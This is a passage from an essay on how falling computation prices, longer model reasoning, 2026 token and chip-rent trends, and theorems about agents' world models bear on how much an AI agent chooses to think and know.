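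Returns can also follow a power law. Suppose the loss is KC^(−α), and the agent minimizes

KC^(−α) + pC.

The best C is (αK/p)^(1/(1+α)), and the loss at that point is proportional to p^(α/(1+α)). If α is 1, a thousandfold price cut lowers the loss by 97%. If α is 0.1, it lowers the loss by only 47%, and removing 90% of the loss would take a price cut of a hundred billion times. The three kinds of returns respond to a thousandfold price cut as follows:

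| Returns to computation | Computation used | Spending | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signal removes a tenth of the loss | doubles | falls about 500-fold | falls about 1,000-fold |
| Value grows with the logarithm | rises 1,000-fold | does not change | falls by three equal steps |
| Loss falls as C^(−0.1) | rises 534-fold | falls by 47% | falls by 47% |

So an agent can use a lot of cheap computation without becoming much better informed. The agent in the first row buys only twice as much computation as before and loses almost nothing, while the agent in the last row buys hundreds of times as much and still has more than half its original loss.

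Some problems bring almost no return until the agent solves them, and the work needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no unknowns needs 2ⁿ trials. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1,000, the agent can handle about ten more unknowns for the same money, such as 50 instead of 40. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, the same fall in price lets a player who examines every line of play look about two turns further ahead.

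In such cases, a better method can help far more than a lower price. In the puzzles that Hu and colleagues gave to language models, the number of pairs of variables to consider rises fortyfold, from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen. The length of the models' answers grew only in proportion to the number of variables, and the models trained to reason at length stayed almost perfectly accurate. Models that had to answer at once failed almost immediately, so the computation was useful, but it did not have to grow fortyfold.

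### What longer reasoning buys AI models

A language model can think for longer by writing more tokens before it answers. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives a rule in which accuracy depends on the logarithm of the computation used to train the model plus the logarithm of the computation used to run it. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 19 openly available models. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation per question and then levels off, early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems and graduate-level science. Because these comparisons are between different models, they combine the effect of longer thinking with the effect of a better model.

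Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, instead varied how long the same model thinks. They gave two models with 32 billion parameters 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached its limit they made it answer. The results for a version of DeepSeek-R1 were:

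| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Points gained per 1,000 tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 6.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 4.4 |
| 6,000 | 50.2% | 1.9 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 1.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | −0.2 |

Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, accuracy grows roughly logarithmically, gaining seven to nine points with each doubling. The next doubling adds only one point. The drop at the end is about half a problem out of 60, which is weak evidence that further thinking does harm, but the table does show that thinking had stopped helping. The other model, s1-32B, also peaked at 12,000 tokens, at 47.6% accuracy.

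We can use this table to work out how much reasoning a user would buy at each price. Suppose a correct answer is worth one dollar. A rational user of the DeepSeek model would stop at 4,000 tokens if the price were 4 cents per thousand, at 8,000 if it were 1 cent, and at 12,000 if it were 0.4 cents. The tenfold price cut triples the amount of reasoning and raises accuracy from 46.5% to 55.8%. Further cuts don't raise accuracy, and the model still gets 44% of the problems wrong. It can't correct those remaining errors by thinking longer in the same way, so they are not a result of rational inattention.

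The best length also depends on how hard the problem is. On a collection of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest. Cheaper tokens would therefore mostly help with hard problems that the model can solve.

Better models can stay accurate on longer problems. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models from one family on simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), it fell about two-thirds of the way to its floor when the list grew by 26 numbers. For the largest (70 billion), the same drop took 364 numbers.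 Each doubling of the number of parameters increased the length needed for this drop by about 60%. However, the larger models did not need fewer tokens for the problems they solved. An ordinary program can add up such lists exactly with very little computation, so the models' errors reflect an unreliable method more than a shortage of computation.

Models can fail at harder puzzles even when they think for much longer. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models on puzzles that range from trivial to hard for humans. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 83.8% correct on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, and two of the other models fell to zero. Average token use rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 to 20,000–61,000. This doesn't establish that reasoning with more computation has fundamental limits, though the paper takes it as a sign of them. Harder puzzles led the models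 to write more, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done on the same puzzles with less or more thinking. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

By Good's theorem, thinking longer, when it is free, never makes a rational agent's decisions worse on average, but it can make a language model's decisions worse. Zhou and colleagues describe a counting problem on which the DeepSeek model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens but had changed its answer to 198 by 8,000 tokens. They read 80 cases in which the model went from a correct answer to a wrong one, and judged that in about two-thirds of them it had explicitly reasoned its way out of the correct answer.

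Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find cases where longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was computer code, Claude's accuracy fell to about 80%, while OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning.

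The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On the fruit questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% correct in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The comparison is between answers to the same question, but it doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may also write more when an attempt has already gone wrong. On logic puzzles, longer answers were consistently worse in this test, but results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget, and some models improved with more reasoning.

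These failures are not typical. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on several standard arithmetic tests. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may be less easily distracted. But the results are a reason to doubt that cheaper computation will automatically give a model better beliefs, because the model also has to stop reasoning at the right point.

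In another of their tasks, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best by far, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. The researchers then added up to 16 examples of other students with their grades, which gave the models information that more reasoning could not. Every model's predictions improved, and the length of reasoning then made little difference for most models.

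## Has computation become cheaper for the AI systems that use it?

The cost of computation for AI systems takes at least four forms: the price of a token, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, the cost of the hardest task that the best current model can do, and the hourly rent for the chip that runs the model. These costs moved in different directions in 2026.

The price that matters depends on the buyer. A shop owner who has an AI model read payment histories cares about the price of a fixed level of performance, because last year's model could already do the job. A laboratory working on an unsolved problem needs the best model available, so it cares about the price of that model. A company that runs its own models rents chips by the hour, and its software determines how many tokens it gets from them.

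### Old abilities at lower prices

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI took well-known models' scores on six tests and looked for cheaper models that later matched those scores. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and scores, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

These rates depend a good deal on where each price record starts. GPT-4 answered 33% of the science questions in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4o later reached 53% at $7.50, and seven months after that, in December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 matched it at 12 cents. The trend over those seven months is equivalent to a roughly 900-fold fall per year. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on short programming problems also ended at Phi-4's 12 cents, but it had started at $3.25 eighteen months earlier, so it fell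 about 9-fold per year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that prices fell more slowly. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. SWE-bench Verified, in the last row, consists of real software repairs.

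| Test | Yearly fall in cost, good-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall in cost, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The last interval is so wide that it allows for no fall at all.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. The most important for a thinking agent is that they measured the price of running the whole test, while Epoch AI measured the price per token. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, and a new one charges $1 per million but uses 8,000 tokens. The price per token has fallen by 90%, but the price per answer has fallen only from 1 cent to 0.8 cents. The other two reasons are that their data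 start later, missing the steep early falls of 2023, and include almost ten times as many models per test.

Both groups found that prices fell faster for stronger performance. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 31-fold fall per year among models in the highest band of scores on the science questions, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. New abilities are expensive at first and become cheap soon afterwards, while the simplest abilities have been cheap for some time.

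Most of the saving came from needing less computation. Gundlach and colleagues showed this using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. The cost of reaching a given score on the science questions with them fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware for a given amount of computation got about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from better algorithms, which here include better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

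### The best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate, however, that running the best available model on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The estimate is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, that score costs ten times as much. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

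Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. On the science questions, the good-value models improved by 1.3 units of log-odds a year, enough to go from 50% correct to 79%. At a constant cost, the improvement was 0.68 units, or from 50% to 66%. Spending mattered less in mathematics, where a model that cost 10 cents to run on the AIME problems did about as well as a one-dollar model had three months earlier.

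When record-setting performance costs more than the previous record did, thinking does not become more expensive for an agent that was content with the old performance, which is still on sale and costs less than before. The agent can now also pay more for performance that nobody could buy previously. If no model could answer a question in 2023, the answer was unavailable at any price, and $3,000 is cheap by comparison. Whether a rational agent pays that much depends on how much the agent has at stake.

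List prices for the most capable models continued to rise in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, as the venture capitalist Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI*. The price of Google's main model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But within days of Fable 5's launch, OpenAI cut the price of a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, widening the price gap between the best models and adequate ones.

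### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

Several indexes track what buyers actually pay for tokens. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) compared two of them in October. Silicon Data, a market-data firm, recorded a fall from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than a dollar. Ramp, which makes software for managing company spending, recorded a similar fall in what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The average price fell even further on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, according to *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026).

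Chip rental prices rose over much of the same period. The table includes Silicon Data's figures for Nvidia's B200 chip, as reported in TMTPost's Chinese news item *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

| Price | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Token, Silicon Data's index | late May to October | −54% |
| Token, Ramp's index | late February to October | −48% |
| Token, OpenRouter average | early January to mid-November | −83% |
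| B200 chip, spot rent | May to November | +28% |
| B200 chip, one-year contract | May to November | +22% |
| B200 chip, two-year contract | May to November | +14% |

Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, sees a threat to AI companies because their costs are rising while their prices fall. The number of tokens a chip can produce in an hour is what matters to someone paying for an AI to think.

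Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This assumes 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. Each chip would then generate about 20 million tokens an hour. If a chip rents for a round $4 an hour, a million output tokens would cost 20 cents.

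The cost of each token depends heavily on the length of the request. To write a token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users. But they must also read a stored record of each user's text, which serves only that user. When requests contain 128,000 tokens, a realistic length for an AI agent working on a large codebase, Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce only a fortieth as much output. The million tokens would then cost $8. Keeping more information in context therefore raises the cost of each further token an agent writes.

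Software can increase output without new chips. Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and a large model to check them all at once, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Switching to a smaller model can raise it much more. If the rent on a chip rises by 28% but the chip produces three times as many tokens an hour, the cost per token still falls by 57%.

Competition also lowered prices. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that from the start of August to early September, the average price businesses paid OpenAI fell 38%, to 48 cents per million tokens, and the average price they paid Anthropic fell 22%, to 90 cents. If Phillips is right that AI companies charge less than their costs, some of this fall may reverse.

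### Cheaper tokens or cheaper models?

The average price of tokens can fall even if no seller lowers a price, because buyers can shift to cheaper models. According to Ramp figures published by the American broadcaster WHIO, $1,000 bought about 20 times as many tokens from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as from the much more capable GPT-5.5. Suppose a company pays $1.40 per million tokens for a strong model and 7 cents for a weak one, and buys the same number of tokens from each. Its average price is about 74 cents per million. If it shifts to buying 30% of its tokens from the strong model and 70% from the weak one, the average falls to about 47 cents, a drop of 36%, although neither model's price has changed.

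Companies moved toward cheaper models in the summer. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% by September, and Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all employees. Long sessions with AI agents also lower the average price, because they reuse a lot of saved text, for which sellers charge much less.

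List prices on OpenRouter suggest that switching to cheaper models mattered a lot in November too. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the daily prices of 374 paid models. Of these, 83% kept the same price all month, and the rest had 129 price cuts and 123 increases. Yet in the four weeks to mid-November, use of paid models on OpenRouter rose 39% with almost no change in spending, which implies that the average price fell by about 28%. A few cuts to very popular models could explain some of this fall, since the count of price changes treats all models equally.

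EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports an even faster change. From October to November, paid use rose 79%, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. The article doesn't name its data source, but it mentions growing use of two low-cost Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the average price probably fell partly because users switched to cheaper models.

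Ramp's own figures show smaller changes. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price fell 21% in a month and that businesses' spending on AI rose 1.65% in October. EconoTimes gives a 40% rise in spending for the same month, so the two sets of figures must cover different buyers. On Ramp's platform, the most capable models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October.

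Switching to a weaker model lowers the cost of a task only if the weaker model can do it well enough. It may be good enough for a routine invoice check, which would then cost a twentieth as much. But the price of answering a question that only the best model can answer stays the same, no matter how far the average price falls.

### A shortage of chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. If both trends continued for two years, demand would grow almost nine times as much as capacity. Epoch AI expected this to raise the price of using large models and move everyday users to smaller ones.

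The capacity estimate is fairly solid. Epoch AI counted Nvidia's newest chips, calculated how quickly they could run Kimi K2.6 and adjusted the result to fit 111 real test runs. The demand estimate is much weaker. It relies mainly on the number of tokens that Google and other providers process, which has been growing about tenfold a year. Those counts combine tokens from large and small models, and prices fell as the counts rose, so some of the growth is a response to lower prices. Demand at a constant price may have grown more slowly.

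The calculation also leaves out improvements in efficiency. If better algorithms triple the amount of work of a given quality that each chip can do each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, capacity for that work grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3), which would be enough to keep up with demand. The shortage would then mostly affect people who want the largest models, and there would be enough computation for tasks that small models can handle. This fits what happened in 2026, when top list prices and chip rents rose while average token prices fell.

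Sellers also rationed use directly. Anthropic reduced its quotas at peak hours and gave users incentives to work at other times. A user who reaches a quota has a fixed budget until it resets, so the posted price of a token no longer measures what they give up to use more computation.

The shortage may already be easing. EconoTimes reports that rents for Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 chips rose by 4.4%, 6.7% and 10.9% in November. Late that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The two reports could both be right, because a monthly average can rise even if rents start to fall in the last weeks. Since May, rents on two-year contracts had risen only half as much as spot rents, which suggests that renters did not expect the shortage to last.

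### More use at lower prices

The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when engines used coal more efficiently, people burned more of it in total. AI companies' supporters often cite this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, when token prices fall. On OpenRouter, the average price fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026, while paid use grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold.

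Use on OpenRouter became less sensitive to price over the year. EconoTimes reports that the price elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of about 1, buyers use more tokens when prices fall but spend about the same amount. The demand curve that Keppo and colleagues derived has the same shape, but it describes one agent making one decision, and a market's response to price can weaken for many other reasons.

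Price alone also can't explain an elasticity of 5.5. Lisk (2026) estimated from OpenRouter data that when the price of a typical product falls by 1%, its use grows by only 0.78%. Use of a single product should respond more strongly to its price than use across the whole market, because a price cut also draws customers from rival products. So much of the growth in the spring must have had other causes, such as better models, new customers and the spread of AI agents.

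OpenRouter's users may also be unusual. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) notes that the data leave out free models and direct subscriptions. It adds that large companies tended to keep the savings from lower prices, while growing companies with AI-based products tended to use more AI.

In Ramp's data, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. At about $16 per employee a month, the price of tokens probably doesn't keep a firm from examining more questions with AI. Someone at the firm has to think of the questions and use the answers, and that person's time has not become cheaper.

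The 44-fold rise in tokens may also come partly from AI systems reasoning for longer about the same matters or repeatedly processing the same text, so it doesn't mean that they examine 44 times as many matters.

### What else the computation could do

A falling token price may not lower the opportunity cost of thinking for an agent with a limited amount of computation. Economists have studied the same problem for human time. In 1965 Gary Becker argued that the full cost of an activity includes the income a person could have earned instead. When wages rise, an evening at the theatre becomes more expensive even if the ticket price stays the same. In 1970 the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that richer people can rationally make less careful decisions, because their time becomes more valuable as they become more productive, which gives them reason to spend less of it researching what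 they buy.

An AI system's owner can often buy more computation, whereas a person cannot buy a longer day. Suppose an agent could check one of its assumptions using 10 units of computation, and the check would prevent $30 of losses on average, making it worth $3 per unit. The agent also has other work that would take 300 units and is worth $5 per unit. If it can use at most 100 units, it uses them all on the other work and skips the check.

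What happens when the budget grows tenfold depends on what else the agent can now do:

| Budget (units) | Other work available | Does the agent make the check? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 units worth $5 each | no |
| 1,000 | the same | yes |
| 1,000 | the same, plus 600 units worth $20 each | yes |
| 1,000 | the same, plus 2,000 units worth $20 each | no |

In the last row, the agent has ten times as much computation but is further from making the check than it was at the start, because the shadow price of a unit of computation has risen from $5 to $20. The agent even drops the $5 work it used to do. Its ignorance about the assumption is still rational, but for a different reason. It now has easily enough computation for the check, but it has more valuable uses for that computation.

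An agent that can buy any amount of computation at $1 a unit makes the check in all four cases. It does everything worth more than $1 a unit, so when new opportunities arise, it buys more computation and gives nothing up. It is like the shop owner in the five-product model who pays for each nat and keeps the same cutoff when the shop adds a sixth product.

The $1 price, however, depends on demand from other buyers. If many agents discover work worth $20 per unit of computation, they bid up the price, because the supply of chips can't grow overnight. Once the price passes $3, the buyer also stops making the check. Improvements in AI can therefore make an hour of chip time more expensive by making what it produces more valuable. Rents for the A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, were still rising in November 2026.

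Actual agents fall between these two cases. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. A company in that position can raise the budget or make its employees choose between uses. If employees have to choose, the posted price of tokens understates what the company gives up for each use. A deployed AI model usually has even less freedom, because the developer or user limits how long it can reason.

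A general gain in efficiency works like a larger budget. If better algorithms let the agent do everything with a tenth of the computation, the check becomes worth $30 a unit and the other work $50 or $200. The order stays the same, so the agent reaches the check only if it finishes the more valuable work. Cheaper computation thus lowers the cutoff for an agent that can buy more at the lower price. For an agent with a fixed budget, it lowers the cutoff only if the budget effectively grows faster than the supply of better uses.

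An efficiency gain that applies only to the check can change which task the agent does first. Suppose a small model becomes good enough to make the check with a twentieth of the computation, while the $20 work still needs the best model. The check is then worth $60 per unit, and even the agent in the last row makes it first. This probably happens often with routine matters, because the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen so quickly in the past few years. A check that needs the best model stays at $3 a unit, and the agent continues to skip it as long as it has enough $20 work to fill its budget.

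## Do broader goals and longer tasks force an agent to model more?

A more capable agent can do more things, and a fact is worth learning only if it could change what the agent does. Take the shop owner's altered contract again, where the customer's reliability wasn't worth studying because signing was best either way. Suppose the shop then grows and the owner can also offer a large contract:

| Action | Customer is reliable (60%) | Customer is unreliable (40%) | Average (dollars) |
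|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small contract | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Large contract | 200 | −200 | 40 |

An owner who learns nothing more about the customer still chooses the small contract, even with the new action available. But an owner who knew the truth would offer the large contract to reliable customers and the small one to the rest, and would earn 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10 = 124 dollars on average. Perfect information is now worth 60 dollars instead of nothing. An hour of study that gives the right verdict 80% of the time is worth 31.20 dollars, so the owner studies even at 25 dollars an hour, although the customer and the price of thinking are the same as before.

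A new action can also make a fact less useful. In the original contract, where an unreliable customer costs the owner 100 dollars, perfect information was worth 40 dollars. If the owner can offer a 10-dollar discount for payment in advance, and every customer accepts, the owner earns 90 dollars from each one, reliable or not. Perfect information is then worth only 6 dollars.

An agent with a single goal can get by on very little knowledge. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a world with n states and m actions available in each. They prove that if all possible worlds were equally likely to begin with, the best policy for any one reward contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about how the world works. With 20 states and two actions, that is 20 bits, and a third action raises it to about 32.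 A complete description of the two-action world takes 760 separate probabilities, and 20 bits could specify about three of them to the nearest percent. The figure is the same however far ahead the agent looks, so a longer horizon doesn't by itself put more information into the policy for a fixed reward, although finding that policy may take more knowledge than it contains.

### Many long tasks

An agent that must succeed at many different tasks needs to know much more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that such an agent's choices contain a world model, meaning here an estimate of the probability that each action leads from any given state to any other. They assume that the world has finitely many states, the agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A task is a sequence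 of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds on every task up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a robot's grip holds 70% of the time. The robot will grip a part ten times, and must bet at the start that either "at most k grips will hold" or "more than k will hold". More than six grips hold 65% of the time, and at most seven hold 62% of the time. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than k" until k reaches 7 and then switches, and an observer who sees it switch at 7 out of 10 can infer that the grip holds about 70% of the time. A robot that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, which narrows the probability to between 60% and 80%, and more grips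 would give a finer estimate.

In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of tasks | Error on a 50% event (percentage points) | Error on a 1% event (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 7.4 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
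| 10,001 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Tasks about a hundred times as deep reduce the error only tenfold. At a depth of 5 or even 101, the agent may still believe that a one-in-a-hundred event never happens. Richens and colleagues point out that this is why agents with short horizons or imperfect success rates can leave rare events out of their models.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A robot with two grips picks the better one whether they hold 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%, so an observer can't narrow down either probability from its choices.

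The theorem assumes competence at every task up to a given depth, which no real agent has. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some tasks, so the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth the agent could handle. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate on a suitable set of tasks is enough, without competence at every task.

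Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of the world, but noted two ways it could fail. First, the agent in the proof can wander at random until it reaches the right state, with no penalty for being slow, so the result might not hold if the agent had to succeed quickly. Second, the goals in the proof refer to the actual state of the world. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden part.

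Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of an agent that is competent at everything. They assume that the world holds far more goals than a limited agent can explore, and prove that for any failure rate below 100%, every imperfect agent exceeds that rate on some task. The proof covers only agents that always take the same action in the same state when pursuing a given goal, so it doesn't rule out a universally competent agent that remembers everything that has happened so far, which Richens and colleagues allow. But Lu and colleagues propose a more realistic alternative. They test an agent on tasks that depend on one transition at a time, and certify its model only for transitions where it does well. An agent that shops online must model the login page and the checkout form accurately, but it can succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never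 needs.

Sometimes an agent also learns things that none of its training goals directly required. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) describes an agent that learned to move a simulated robot arm to given positions. The world model extracted from this agent was good enough to train nearly optimal policies for goals about the arm's velocity. An arm's next position depends on how fast it is moving, which probably explains why the agent learned about both.

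### Changes in the world

The theorems so far concern new goals in a world whose workings stay the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must learn what causes what if it has to cope with changes in the world itself. Their theorem covers a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the events it is about. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent decides well however someone shifts or fixes individual variables. In almost all such cases, an optimal agent's decisions reveal the causal relationships among all the variables that influence its payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model recovered from its decisions may lack weak causal links, and the model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's losses.

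An agent in an unchanging world can rely on the correlation between a falling barometer and approaching rain. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know that barometers don't cause rain. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

But even an agent that can adapt to every such change doesn't have to model everything. Suppose rain raises both umbrella sales and the level of the river. An umbrella seller who doesn't use the river to predict sales never has to learn how rain affects the river.

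### How wrong a harmless model can be

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much a model can get wrong without affecting the plans that an agent makes with it. A planning agent works out how good a state is by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that comes next:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)].

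Here π is the policy that chooses the action A in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, v gives each state a value, and γ discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same results with both. For example, a delivery robot could use a model that doesn't distinguish between two corridors, as long as both are equally good for every delivery.

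If the agent has to evaluate more policies or use more value functions, the set of equally good models can only shrink, until just the true model is left. Grimm and colleagues also calculated how fast this happens when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k value functions, none of them redundant, the number of independent ways in which a model can still differ from the truth is at most

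|S|(|S||A| − mk).

A world with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 separate probabilities. The bound then gives:

| Policies | Value functions | Ways the model can still differ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1,900 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 500 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

An agent that only evaluates one policy can have a mostly wrong model, even if it has to handle every possible value function, because it doesn't need to know what its other actions would do. Broadening an agent's goals adds more to what it must model when it can also take a wider range of actions, and vice versa.

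However, redundant goals don't require a better model. If a robot's model correctly predicts both how many parcels it will deliver and how much power it will use under each policy, it also predicts any weighted sum of the two. A thousand goals that mix the two in different proportions require no more knowledge than the original pair. So the variety of an agent's goals is a better guide to how much it must model than their number.

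Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should fit its model to its intended use instead of trying to predict everything. They prove that a model chosen to match observed events as closely as possible can be wrong for planning, even when another model of the same size would have worked perfectly. They see the same principle in MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model. This is close to rational inattention, since the agent deliberately leaves out details that don't affect its decisions.

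### When the task comes later

An agent often has to learn things before it knows what it will use them for. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, used this fact to repair a famous 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed to have proved that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth points out that they proved only that the best regulator with no needless randomness always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. By this standard, a device that just copies its input is a model. Richens and colleagues add that a device that takes the same action in every state also counts as one.

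In the repaired version, the agent receives some data, decides what to store, and then learns which task it faces. Suppose the shop owner reads a customer's file in the morning and the customer proposes a contract in the afternoon. If the owner would gain G dollars from the contract with a reliable customer and lose L dollars with an unreliable one, the owner should sign when the chance that the customer is reliable is above L/(G + L). An owner who expects one contract with equal gains and losses only has to remember whether the chance is above 50%, which takes one bit. If the customer might propose any of three contracts, with thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, the owner must remember which quarter of the range the chance falls in, which takes two bits. With a threshold at every whole percent, it takes about 6.6 bits. If any contract is possible, the owner must remember the exact chance.

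Wentworth's theorem applies the same reasoning to any system. It requires an agent that decides optimally and stores as little as it can. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two sets of data support different beliefs about the system, at least one task calls for different actions. The agent must then store exactly its probabilities for the states of the system and can forget everything else, such as who wrote the customer's file.

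Real agents are not optimal, but Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents that come close. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and both lead to a state where they call for different actions. Let ρ be the minimum chance of reaching that state within T steps, γ the discount factor and g the loss from acting wrongly there. The agent must remember which environment it is in if its total loss compared with an optimal agent is below

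½ργᵀg.

If ρ is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and g is 10, this threshold is 0.87 when the state is 10 steps away but only 0.013 when it is 50 steps away. A slightly careless agent may therefore forget differences that rarely come up, matter little or lie far in the future. If γ is 0.99 instead, the threshold at 50 steps is 1.5, so an agent that gives more weight to the future has to remember more. An agent loses nothing by forgetting differences between environments that never change the best action.

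### Competence has a price

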